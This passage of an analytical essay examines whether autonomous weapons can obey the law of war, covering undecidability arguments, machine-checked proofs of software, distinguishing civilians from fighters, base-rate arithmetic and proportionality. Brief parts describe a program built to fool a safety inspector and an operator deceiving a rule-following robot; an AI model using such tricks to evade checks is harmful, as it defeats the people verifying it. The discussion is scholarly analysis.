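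The theorem does not establish how often a real inspector would meet one of the bad cases, and it is compatible with a drone that errs on one contrived program in a trillion. Englert and colleagues say in a remark near the end that such cases "might or might not be rare and artificially construed". They reasonably add that "most programs" is hard even to define when there are infinitely many, since the proportions depend on how one encodes the programs.

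Their best defence is that the situations a robot meets in war are not a random sample, because an enemy, like the villainess, wants to fool it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this with a program that runs a copy of the inspector on itself and then does the opposite of what the inspector predicted. It makes sense to plan for the worst case against such an opponent.

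But an inspector can ensure that it never passes malicious code by passing a program only when it has a proof that the program is safe, though it will then reject some harmless code. The trolley case excludes this option by allowing only release or custody, whereas a real railway would let the engineer go home and refuse to install her software. The choice is harder for the drone above the convoy, since both shooting and holding fire may kill people, but that difficulty would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

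A more basic problem is that autonomous weapons do not normally inspect software. A loitering munition looking for a rocket launcher puts an image of fixed size through a neural network, which performs a long but fixed series of arithmetic operations. Melo and colleagues note that such networks always halt. The munition will get an answer, but the answer may be false, and theorems about halting are irrelevant to that danger. Of the four cases, the rusted switch is the best model of a battlefield, because a soldier or drone that makes a mistake is usually missing a fact.

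The theorem does matter to whoever approves weapons. Englert and colleagues imagine a defence ministry that buys networked weapons with many components from a single foreign company and wants to check all the embedded software for sabotage. No general-purpose checker will catch every hidden function. They add that the same limit applies to the robot's own program, which supports the suspicion that the moral behaviour of AI systems is hard to predict or verify. This is a real problem for a state that reviews new weapons under Article 36, but it concerns inspecting the weapons, not whether they obey the law.

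The theorem also gives no reason to favour soldiers over machines. Englert and colleagues do not say whether a human guard could always judge the villainess's code correctly. If human thought is a kind of computation, the theorem applies to the guard as well. If it is not, somebody would still have to show that people can solve the halting problem, and nobody has.

Under Article 57, the law of war requires only what is feasible, not an inspector that never errs. The theorem refutes the promise of a robot that always acts morally. But Arkin, whose work the paper cites, told delegates in Geneva only that robots might do better than soldiers, and results about worst cases do not apply to that kind of comparison.

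Englert and colleagues warn that a government whose drone had killed the wrong people might dismiss the deaths as "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception". They call this a misconstrued use of their theorem. No single case defeats every checker, so mathematics never shows that a particular killing was unavoidable. A court could still ask why the army had not used a better program or held its fire.

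### A drone that never stops deliberating

A later essay, Passamonti's *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024), applies the halting problem to moral reasoning. Passamonti argues that Turing machines are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them", so a machine facing a moral question cannot determine in advance whether it will find an answer or search forever. One example is a "Moral Checking Machine", which would have to determine beforehand whether moral reasoning will reach a result. Another is a military drone confronted with human shields, which might never reach a decision, whereas a human, according to Passamonti, always does.

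The premise is stronger than what Turing proved. No algorithm can predict the outcome of *every* program, but the outcome of many programs is easy to predict. For example, anyone who reads a program that scores ten options and picks the highest can see that it will finish.

A time limit is also a simple remedy. Melo and colleagues describe how developers already stop language models after a fixed number of steps, because the models might otherwise produce text indefinitely. A drone instructed not to fire if it has no answer within two seconds always reaches a decision. That decision may be a bad one, but a pilot under the same pressure may also make a bad decision, and how often each does so can be measured.

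The contrast with people is doubtful too, because people also dither and run out of time. If we count a pilot who does nothing as having decided not to fire, we should count the drone's default the same way. A default may not be a moral judgement at all, but that is a philosophical claim about what judgement is, and the halting problem does not support it.

### Programs that come with a proof

Turing's theorem limits an inspector who must be able to judge any program. A designer has to verify only one program, and can write it so that its behaviour is easy to prove, for instance by giving every loop a fixed limit.

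Melo and colleagues use Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result on the halting problem to any question about what a program computes, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every AI system, whether its outputs always meet a given standard. But they also show that infinitely many systems provably meet the standard, because designers can build them from proven parts using operations that preserve the property. One simple way is to add a filter that checks each output and substitutes a harmless one if the check fails. In a weapon, the harmless output would presumably be not to fire.

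*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for university teachers, applies Rice's theorem to content moderation, code review and the verification of "aligned" AI, and concludes that guarantees in these fields "can never be total". This is true of a tool that has to handle all programs, but not of a guarantee for a single program. By contrast, Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether we can decide that a machine is moral or contained.

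Englert and colleagues themselves recommended the designer's route. If states regulate such machines, they wrote, producers should have to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. They also wanted a tamper-proof log, a registered custodian for each robot, and official approval of each type. They insisted that none of this was meant to justify the weapons, and they thought it best never to develop them.

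In 2014 the recommendation sounded impractical because large proofs were slow to produce. Programmers had completed a few, including one for CompCert, a compiler for the language C, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists among the notable successes. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

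AI has made such proofs easier to produce. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them because, as Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains, a small program, itself verified, checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid. It therefore doesn't matter whether a proof was written by a person or by a model prone to making things up. The checker in this project was Rocq, formerly called Coq, one of the three tools that Englert and colleagues had suggested.

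The proofs cover 239 entry points, where existing test programs feed data into the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, for each one, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs. Inspecting the kilobyte of memory looked hopeless because an inspector would have had to check the possibilities one by one. A proof avoids that, just as a schoolchild can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding up every pair.

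These results do not contradict Turing, and they do not show that Claude could prove the villainess's software safe. Some programs cannot be proved safe, and a skilled saboteur would try to write one. A buyer who insists on a proof refuses those programs.

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, however. For the 123 libraries, that statement was easy to find. OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the project automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications, and that Claude also proved that a compression routine in the Linux kernel matches its published standard. It is clear what counts as a crash, and a compression format has a written definition. Tolmach and Klaus, two employees of a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to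 produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the world behind it.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a compression program that had a buffer overflow, a dangerous kind of memory error, even though it had been proved correct. The fault was in the software that ran the program, which the proof did not cover.

A maker could plausibly prove that a weapon meets some useful specifications, such as that its software never sends a firing command after a set time, or while its position reading is outside a set area. The ICRC wants states to impose these kinds of limits. The proof would cover the reading and not the actual position, so an enemy who sent false satellite signals might still make the weapon fire in the wrong place. To prove that the weapon never attacks a civilian, the maker would first have to define a civilian in terms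 of sensor data, and nobody has such a definition.

Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty with their filter is writing the test it applies. Franco and Gershenson assume that somebody has already identified a dangerous program, and call danger more of an ethical and philosophical problem than a computational one. Most of the formal claim's force against weapons therefore depends on the specification claim. If nobody can write the rule down, nobody can prove that a machine will follow it, whether or not the halting problem is decidable.

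Franco and Gershenson also show that agents can each be safe alone, whatever input they get, but unsafe together, which would matter for swarms. For example, one agent might only send the number 7 to its neighbour and then stop, while a second stops at once unless it receives a 7, in which case it runs a dangerous program. Two drones from different manufacturers could likewise be dangerous together even though each has a valid proof of safety. A reviewer would need a proof for the swarm as a whole, which requires access to every manufacturer's code.

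### No theorem in Geneva

These proofs seem to have played no part in the UN talks. A web search for "halting problem" and "undecidability" among CCW papers finds indexes such as Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, but no working paper or statement that uses either idea. The search does not cover the full text of every document, so a delegate may have mentioned a theorem in passing.

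The campaign could easily have known of the Darmstadt proof. Englert and colleagues thank Jürgen Altmann, a founder of ICRAC, for comments on an earlier draft, and write that their considerations make "a strong case" for the ban that ICRAC wanted. If campaigners decided against using the proof, they were probably wise, since any government could have objected that human soldiers cannot solve the halting problem either. The proof would not have helped Pakistan, which claimed that the weapons "cannot be programmed to comply". That claim needs a reason to think that programmers cannot turn the law's terms into code, and Turing's theorem does not provide one.

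## Can a machine tell a civilian from a fighter?

Sharkey (2012) argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that nobody has a definition of a civilian that a computer could use, which is a reason to think that programmers cannot turn the law's terms into code. He listed two other gaps: robots lack sensors good enough to separate fighters from civilians, and they lack the common sense to understand what is happening on a battlefield. The missing definition is a specification claim, the poor sensors are a capability claim, and common sense is harder to classify.

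### Sensors, definitions and common sense

Sharkey wrote that cameras, infrared detectors, sonar and lasers could establish that something was a human being, but not much else. Some laboratory systems could recognise faces in still pictures, but he doubted that they would be much use against moving people or from the air. He pointed out that British teenagers beat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. These claims are about the equipment of 2012, and anyone can test them again with newer equipment.

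The argument about definitions applies whatever equipment a machine has. A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write in a programming language, but the programmer has to specify every element. Sharkey compared such a procedure to a knitting pattern or a recipe. The law provides little of the detail needed. Sharkey noted that the 1949 Geneva Convention calls for common sense, and that Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only negatively, as someone who is not a combatant.

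A robot that recognised every uniform would still lack awareness of the battlefield. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination may be computationally intractable, but he conceded that machines might manage limited visual discrimination in "certain narrowly constrained circumstances" within fifty years. He added in a footnote that, as a scientist, he could not exclude some "black swan event" that would change his mind. Yet the passage opens by stating, without qualification, that armed autonomous robots "cannot discriminate" in a way that would satisfy the law. His case for a ban needed only the hedged claim, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to field the weapon.

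Sharkey's example of weak discrimination is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that dives at hostile radars. It cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. This is an imperfect example of confusing civilian with military, because under Article 52 of the Protocol an object can become a military objective through its location or use. An enemy air-defence radar is therefore normally a lawful target even on a school roof, and the protection for the children underneath comes from the rules on proportionality and precautions. The example better illustrates missing context, since a Harpy may identify the radar correctly every time without detecting the most important fact, that there are children below. A better radar receiver would not provide that information.

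### Does a machine need a definition?

A negative definition is not an obstacle in itself. Defining even numbers also defines odd ones, and a programmer who could define who may be attacked would likewise have defined everyone else. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) lists the people who may be attacked: members of a state's armed forces, members of an organised armed group who have a "continuous combat function", and civilians for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Fighters who are hors de combat may not be attacked.

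These terms are hard to code for two different reasons. "Direct part in hostilities" is vague at the edges, and lawyers disagree about whom it covers. "Member of the armed forces" is precise, since an army knows who its soldiers are, but a camera can't detect membership directly. Soldiers can't either, so they rely on its usual visible signs, such as a uniform or a military vehicle.

Machine learning offers computers a way round the missing definition. Engineers collect thousands of pictures, label each one, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the labels. They need an exact description of the procedure, but not of the concept the network learns. Software has recognised dogs in photographs for years, though nobody has written a definition of a dog that works on photographs. So even if Sharkey was right that we lack a definition of a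 civilian, that doesn't prove a machine cannot pick civilians out.

The difficulty returns with the labels, because someone has to correctly mark each example as a fighter or a civilian. This is easy when fighters wear uniforms. But suppose a man on a hillside is talking into a phone. He may be directing mortar fire or calling his mother, and the picture would look the same in both cases. A network couldn't learn the difference from even a million such pictures because they don't show it, though a recording of the call might.

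A network also learns whatever features happen to separate its training examples, whether or not they matter legally. If most people holding something long and thin in the training pictures are fighters, the network may learn to react to long, thin objects. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defence of autonomous weapons, Nathan Wood (2026) imagines a drone with this kind of fault, which mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

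Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied artificial intelligence for decades, objected in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a briefing paper for the third CCW meeting, that learning algorithms still need data in formats that somebody has specified beforehand, whereas a person can respond to anything that turns up. The objection has weakened because current models can take in text, pictures and sound together. It keeps some force for autonomous weapons, which, in the words of Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), select targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". A small munition has only the sensors its makers fitted and cannot ask who lives in a house.

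So the specification claim holds, but only in a narrower form than Sharkey gave it. Examples can replace a definition when a person's status shows in their clothing or equipment, but neither would help when that status depends on facts that the sensors do not record.

### Knowing which facts matter

What Sharkey called common sense includes the ability to work out what other people intend. Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello discussed this ability in a 2012 chapter on moving robotic warfare into places where civilians live. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs cites them for the point that a robot in peacekeeping or counter-insurgency would have to analyse intentions to tell combatants from noncombatants. If a fighter and a shopkeeper dress alike, the clearest difference between them may be what each intends to do.

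Another part is the frame problem, the difficulty of knowing which facts matter to a decision without working through all the facts that don't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it with three imaginary robots. The first fails because it misses an obvious consequence of its own action. The second considers consequences but gets lost in irrelevant ones, and the third fails because it is busy listing everything it has decided to ignore.

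Briggs, then a researcher at Tufts University, shows how this affects a robot with a deliberately simple moral rule: do not knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to your operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. But when ordered to turn left and go straight, it drives into the same tower, because nobody told it that driving forward can topple what is in front of it. The programmer can add that fact, but the red tower might also be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might fall on it, and the list of additions has no obvious end. A robot that checked every possibility before moving would hardly move.

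The operator then lies to the robot, telling it that its sensor is faulty and the tower is really green, and the robot accepts this. An improved robot relies on its own sensors, so the operator says instead that the owner has given him the tower. An even stricter model rejects whatever it is told by anyone who has once given a forbidden order, which makes it useless to an honest operator who merely forgot which tower was which.

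In this example the robot breaks a fully specified rule because it has the wrong facts. A perfect definition of "civilian" would have the same problem. Sharkey made this complaint about Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, the software meant to keep military robots within the law. He wrote that it relied entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built, and that it had no means of its own to tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank.

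Briggs thought that nothing in principle prevents a solution, though it might be far in the future. That makes the frame problem a capability claim, and it is becoming dated because the problem is worst for programs that reason from an explicit list of rules, as his robot does. A trained network does not list its inferences one by one, so it does not get stuck sorting them. But it may still fail to account for a fact that rarely mattered in its training. For example, men digging beside a road at night could be burying a bomb or mending a burst water main, and a repair is more likely if the taps ran dry that afternoon.

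Suchman extended the argument from the programs to the law itself. An officer who orders a patrol to search a village does not list everything the patrol might meet, and relies on the soldiers to work out what the order means when they get there. In her view, the law of war similarly "presupposes capacities of situational awareness that it does not, and cannot, fully specify". The vagueness is useful among people who have those capacities, because it lets a general rule fit unforeseen situations. A machine's designers, however, must state the conditions for each action unambiguously and in advance.

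Suchman's argument explains well why lawyers have never produced the definition that Sharkey was looking for, but it is less conclusive as evidence about machines. She says that it rests "not on principle" but on empirical evidence, so newer evidence could overturn it. Yet she also states flatly that situational awareness cannot be translated into executable code. She told the meeting that the task "would appear to be" intractable, where Sharkey had only suspected that it "may be". The contrast between interpretation and explicit conditions is also less clear for trained networks, whose designers do not write out a condition for every action.

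Suchman's most practical point comes from the computer scientist David Parnas, who wrote about the software for the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Parnas distinguished a program's correctness, which is whether it does what its specification requires, from its ability to assess whether the situation is one the specification was written for. Proofs can establish correctness. To test the second, Suchman argues, developers need repeated trials in conditions very close to real use, which they cannot run with complex, deadly weapons. That is probably too strong, since an army can fly unarmed drones over exercises full of actors. But actors follow a script, while real enemies, as she observes, work hard to defeat the other side's assumptions about them.

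### Is the weapon unlawful, or only the attack?

Lawyers who defend autonomous weapons mostly argue that the law does not require a weapon to have common sense, rather than claiming that machines have it. They compare these weapons to a rifle, which cannot tell a civilian from a fighter either.

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) is a reply to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* by two lawyers at the US Naval War College. It distinguishes two sets of rules. One bans certain weapons outright, such as biological weapons, which are unlawful even against enemy soldiers. The other governs how weapons are used, so shooting a prisoner with a rifle is unlawful even though the rifle itself is lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher accuse Human Rights Watch of conflating the two.

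Their main example is the Scud, the inaccurate missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Firing it at troops in open desert could be lawful, but firing it towards a city was unlawful because it could not reliably hit any of the military objectives there. By the same reasoning, they argue, a machine "completely incapable" of recognising civilians could be used lawfully where there are no civilians to hit. An army could use one against tanks in a remote desert, and a navy could launch one from warships far from shipping lanes.

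This defeats the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with distinction. It is less effective against the critics' more careful statements. Sharkey called for a ban on lethal targeting by "free-ranging" robots, and Suchman set aside defensive systems that react to unambiguous signals from unmanned devices. Schmitt and Thurnher make an exception for anti-personnel weapons designed for use in cities, which they write are unlawful in themselves if they can't tell civilians from combatants. A weapon that can't do so must stay within a set area, and arguably a set time, because few places are always empty of civilians. Both sides could therefore agree that a robot hunting people in a town is unlawful if it can't tell which of them are civilians. They disagree about whether engineers will ever build one that can, and about whether states need a new treaty in the meantime.

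Schmitt and Thurnher thought Sharkey too pessimistic about the technology. They listed sensors that measure an object's shape, speed, material and type of propulsion, listen to it, intercept its communications and watch it for hours. These capabilities are impressive for identifying tanks and aircraft, but apart from intercepting communications and watching for hours, they are of little help in determining whether a particular man belongs to an armed group.

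Wood updates this defence and adapts it to the kind of war being fought. He points out that most autonomous weapons now in use or development attack equipment, and that identifying equipment is largely object recognition. Combat aircraft fly faster than airliners, and warships look different from other ships. But a missile that homes in on radar may target a civilian radar station, and an anti-tank weapon that detects engine noise may strike a digger. Wood answers that commanders must know about these faults and keep the weapons away from places where the faults would matter.

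Wood argues that a machine attacking people in uniform has to recognise the uniform about as well as a soldier would, and that machines already can. He also thinks that critics who demand mind-reading have misread the rule on surrender. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the duty to be clear lies with the person giving up. Dropping a weapon and raising both hands is a visible pattern, as is a white flag, and ships and aircraft have recognised signals too. Wood reports that some autonomous platforms already recognise such gestures. This is a good answer to Guarini and Bello on surrender, where the legal test is an outward sign rather than a hidden intention, but it does not help with the shopkeeper, who has no sign to give.

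Wood's other main argument is that an autonomous weapon with a poor view of the ground is no more unlawful than a fast jet. Courts judge an attacker on what the attacker could reasonably have known at the time, a principle called the Rendulic rule, after a German general tried at Nuremberg. The law does not expect the pilot of a fast jet to know that an enemy on the ground is wounded, even though an infantryman clearing a trench could hear the enemy scream.

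But what an attacker can know depends partly on the attacker's choice of weapon, and Wood accepts that a machine's sensors and its distance from the fighting determine the standard of care. A small drone with a camera, hovering a few metres above a trench, sees roughly what an infantryman there sees. The Rendulic rule then holds whoever sent it to a high standard, and offers little defence to a commander who chose software that cannot use the camera's images.

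Wood's hardest case involves the drone that confuses mops with rifles. An enemy headquarters in a city holds soldiers and up to ten civilian cleaners and secretaries, and Wood supposes that the headquarters is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. The drone would kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it would misidentify them as armed. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful, and that bombing the building when the drone is available would be unlawful.

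One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, while the drone picks her out and shoots her, which the principle of distinction seems to forbid. Wood replies that only people carry out attacks. The commander directed an attack at the headquarters, and the drone then "executes processes", as a guided missile does. The comparison of the two deaths is persuasive, but Wood's reply depends on the headquarters being a military objective, which gives the commander a lawful target before the drone identifies anyone. If the same drone were sent to look for fighters in a market, there would be no such target. Whether the attack had a lawful target would then depend on the judgements that the drone gets wrong.

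### Fighters without uniforms, the wounded and the deceivers

In many wars fighters dress like everyone else, and in a failed state civilians may carry rifles too. Wood admits that in these conditions it is practically impossible for a machine to tell the two apart when nobody is fighting, and adds that soldiers can't do it either. His solution is to hold fire until a person does something hostile, such as aiming a weapon at friendly troops. Article 50 of the Protocol supports him by requiring attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

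A machine can risk waiting, as Heyns had noted, but Wood concedes that taking part in hostilities can be hard to recognize. It can mean keeping lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to a combat unit or laying a roadside bomb. A machine programmed to be cautious would treat all these people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence, and so would let many of them go. This use of the weapon is lawful, but an army fighting insurgents might not accept it. If the army loosened the rule to catch the lookouts, it would face Sharkey's problem again.

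Wounded soldiers don't signal their condition the way surrendering soldiers do by raising their hands. Article 41 protects those who "should be recognized" as incapable of defending themselves, so an injured soldier who keeps shooting remains a target. A man lying still beside a rifle may be dead, unconscious or taking aim. Wood suggests that a weapon which cannot recognise incapacity should attack only people who are clearly not incapacitated. An engineer could, for instance, require that the target be upright and moving, but a wounded man staggering away would also meet that test.

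Deception works against both human soldiers and machines. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that weaker sides have pretended to be civilians for centuries, and that nobody called human-operated weapons indiscriminate just because the trick sometimes worked. They add that treating deception as grounds for a ban would give enemies a reason to practise more of it. That is a fair legal point, but it leaves out a practical difference. A trick that fools one sentry may fail with the next, whereas copies of the same software share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one munition will probably fool them all until somebody changes the program. An enemy could also learn what makes the machine fire and arrange for civilians to display it.

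### Ten fighters among a thousand people

The share of flagged people who are civilians depends on how many fighters are in the area. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 10 are fighters, and a weapon's software identifies both fighters and civilians correctly 99% of the time. It flags about 10 fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the 990 civilians, also about 10 people, so anyone it flags is as likely to be a civilian as a fighter.

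If *p* is the share of fighters in the population and *a* is the accuracy for both groups, the share of flagged people who really are fighters is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). With *a* fixed at 99%, the result changes with the population:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |
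| 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |
| 990 | 980.1 | 0.1 | 99.99% |

The top row supports the critics. In this town, half the people selected by a "99% accurate" weapon would be civilians, even though that accuracy sounds safe. Schmitt and Thurnher read the rule on doubt as forbidding an attack when a reasonable attacker would hesitate, and a reasonable attacker would surely hesitate if the target were as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. The software could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 1,900 if 19 flags in 20 were to be right and it still caught 99% of the fighters.

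The bottom row supports the lawyers. Along a trench line where nearly everyone is a soldier, the same software would flag one civilian in ten such attacks. We therefore can't say whether it can tell a civilian from a fighter without specifying where it is used. Schmitt and Thurnher's own proposal for handling doubt allows for this. The software would add up evidence, lowering its estimate that a person is a fighter if the person is the size of a child and raising it if the person fires a weapon. Before launch, the commander would set the threshold for attack according to how active the enemy is in the area.

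Each civilian near the trench still has a 1% chance of being taken for a soldier by the software, however, and the total is low only because so few civilians are there. The commander also has to estimate the share of fighters, which may be unknown in a town full of insurgents. The 99% is uncertain too, since a figure measured on one population may not hold for another.

The same arithmetic applies to a soldier who is right 99% of the time. Tests and battlefield records have to establish how often soldiers and machines are actually right. A soldier can often look again. If the second look made its mistakes independently of the first, an attacker who required both looks to identify a fighter would flag about 0.1 civilians in the town instead of 10, and would still find nearly all the fighters. But a hoe that looked like a rifle the first time will probably look like one the second time. The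 second look helps only if it adds different evidence, such as whether the man shoots.

A weapon that stays in the air for a long time can wrongly select more civilians because it assesses the same people repeatedly. Suppose it reassesses everyone in the town once an hour and attacks on a single positive result. If each assessment had an independent 1% chance of error, the weapon would wrongly select about 21% of the civilians within a day, or 210 people. In practice, it would repeat some errors on the same people, so the total would be lower, but it would still grow as people appeared in different light and postures. This is a technical reason for the ICRC's proposal to limit how long, as well as where, such a weapon may search.

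## Can proportionality be calculated?

Even if an autonomous weapon never mistook a civilian for a fighter, its use could still break the law of war, because attacks on lawful targets often kill civilians nearby. The rule on proportionality requires weighing those deaths against the military advantage, and critics say that no machine can do this. Armies already use computers for part of the assessment, so the dispute is over whether machines can do the rest.

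### The easy problem and the hard one

In his 2012 article, Sharkey split proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is keeping civilian harm down by choosing the most suitable weapon and aiming it well. The US military already had software for this, known as "bugsplat". The hard problem is deciding whether to use force at all in a particular situation.

Arkin suggested that robots could calculate proportionality better than people. Sharkey replied that this concerned only the easy problem, which is choosing the weapon that would kill fewer civilians. Suppose a target is near a school with 200 children. The software might find a bomb that would kill 50 of them where another would kill them all. That solves the easy problem, but 50 dead children may still be far too many.

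The hard problem includes questions that a table of blast effects can't answer, such as whether a strike will set back the attacker's own aims by turning local people against it. Sharkey called the proportionality decision qualitative and subjective, and insisted that experienced, accountable commanders should make it. He was making both a specification claim, that nobody can write down how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and a moral claim, that a person should answer for the decision. Only the specification claim depends on whether anyone can calculate proportionality.

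### How an army estimates civilian harm

The American procedure is called collateral damage estimation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets it out for all the US armed forces. In outline, planners work through five questions:

1. Can we positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects?
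3. Would another weapon, or another way of attacking, spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the advantage, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

Planners answer the middle three questions largely with tables and worksheets. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus from August 2026 lists what students need: reference tables of "collateral effects radii", a worksheet for analysing aimpoints, another for estimating casualties, and software. The radii show how far from the point of impact each weapon may do harm. To estimate casualties, planners work out roughly how many people will be in the affected buildings at that time of day and what share of them the weapon would hurt.

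Schmitt and Thurnher, the two lawyers who answered Human Rights Watch, had no doubt that engineers could program a weapon to estimate civilian harm, because the estimate uses objective data and scientific formulas. The results can still be wrong. The trade publication Defense Daily has carried the argument that recalibrating the American model could correct any systematic overestimate or underestimate of civilian deaths. The Pentagon responds that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data from past strikes. Investigators can settle such a dispute by comparing the estimate with a count of the dead.

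Counting cannot settle the fifth question, which involves human authorisation. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that the greater the likely harm in the estimate, the more senior the approving officer must be. That officer still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage, which the tables do not include. In an unplanned attack, the pilot or the commander on the ground often makes this judgment.

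### Two weapons and a missing number

Suppose a commander can attack a target with either of two weapons. Weapon A destroys it with probability 0.9 and kills 6 civilians on average, while weapon B destroys it with probability 0.7 and kills 2. To compare them by arithmetic, we have to express the value of destroying the target in the same unit as the harm, which is expected civilian deaths. Call this value V. A then scores 0.9V − 6 and B scores 0.7V − 2, so A scores higher when V is more than 20.

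| V | Score of A | Score of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4.2 | −0.6 | neither, as both scores are negative |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | B |
| 20 | 12 | 12 | no difference |
| 30 | 21 | 19 | A |

The arithmetic is simple once someone assigns a value to V, but the law doesn't specify one. Two commanders who agree on every fact will choose different weapons if one thinks V is 10 and the other thinks 30.

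Sharkey's easy problem is therefore easy only when the weapons work equally well. Here B kills fewer civilians but fails more often, so even the choice of weapon requires a value for V. Sometimes a better plan makes V unnecessary. If the commander can see whether the first shot failed, and fire B again if it did, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, while expected deaths rise to 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6. This plan is better than A on both counts, whatever V is, provided the target stays where it is and the second shot is as good as the first. Software that searched for such plans could save lives without comparing a life with a military gain.

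The legal test, however, is whether the harm is "excessive", not whether a sum of benefits and harms comes out positive. An attack might do somewhat more harm than good on a commander's scale without the harm being excessive. Some lawyers go further and think an attack is unlawful only if the imbalance is clear, but Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, rejects this reading as unsupported by the Protocol's wording. A positive score doesn't make an attack lawful either, because Article 57 separately requires feasible steps to reduce civilian harm. A commander who fired A when firing B twice was feasible would presumably break that rule even if V were 1,000.

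Lawyers also disagree about what belongs in V. The Protocol counts only "concrete and direct" advantage, so a vague hope of lowering enemy morale would hardly qualify. Schmitt and Thurnher leave out the safety of the attacker's own troops but note that some commentators include it. A programmer would have to decide what to include before choosing any number.

### No common unit

Wagner, a law professor, makes the critics' case most fully. He argues that nobody can define "excessive" in the abstract because what counts as excessive depends on the circumstances of each attack. Military advantage and civilian loss are also different kinds of quantity, and there is no accepted value for a tank in civilian lives. He quotes a concession in a 2000 report to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal that one "cannot easily assess the value of innocent human lives" against a military objective.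 An autonomous weapon would have to value the advantage and the loss, then determine how the two relate, while the facts behind both kept changing.

Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in *Losing Humanity*. The law judges an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided, and the organisation thought no programmer could duplicate the "psychological processes in human judgment" that this takes. But a machine might not have to duplicate them, just as a pocket calculator gets a sum right without duplicating an accountant's psychology. It could in principle meet the legal standard by correctly predicting what a reasonable commander would decide, provided that reasonable commanders decide alike.

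Wagner describes a general who watched two hours of video in an office on another continent and then ordered the destruction of a compound with civilians inside. Insurgents had been walking in and out with weapons, and the general reasoned that this should have warned the civilians that the compound was now a lawful target. His reasoning was legally unsound, because civilians who ignore a warning must still be counted when weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Wagner argues that if a senior general reasons this way, it is far from clear whose reasoning should go into an autonomous weapon's code.

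Other legal writers agree that the rule is loose. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) calls it "singularly subjective and indeterminate". Bohrer writes in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels* that reasonable commanders often weigh the same considerations differently even when the facts are clear, and that the law is deliberately flexible about this instead of setting a bright line.

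Some comparisons are still possible without a common unit. Killing one civilian to destroy a headquarters that is directing an offensive is not excessive, and killing five hundred to hit one truck is. People can be sure of both judgments without knowing how many lives a headquarters is worth. Wagner himself quotes the remark that proportion is "an elastic concept, but not indefinitely elastic". The cases between these extremes are harder, and any program that decides them implicitly sets limits on V, which the law leaves unspecified. A program that picks A over B acts as if V were above 20, even if nobody entered that number.

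Wagner's conclusion is more cautious than his argument might suggest. He thinks autonomous weapons could lawfully attack remote targets with few civilians nearby, but he considers such cases too few to make the weapons useful. He also ties his doubts to "this stage" of technology, adding that they may hold for longer. But better technology will not produce a formula for proportionality if the problem is that the law contains none.

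### Limits that a commander sets in advance

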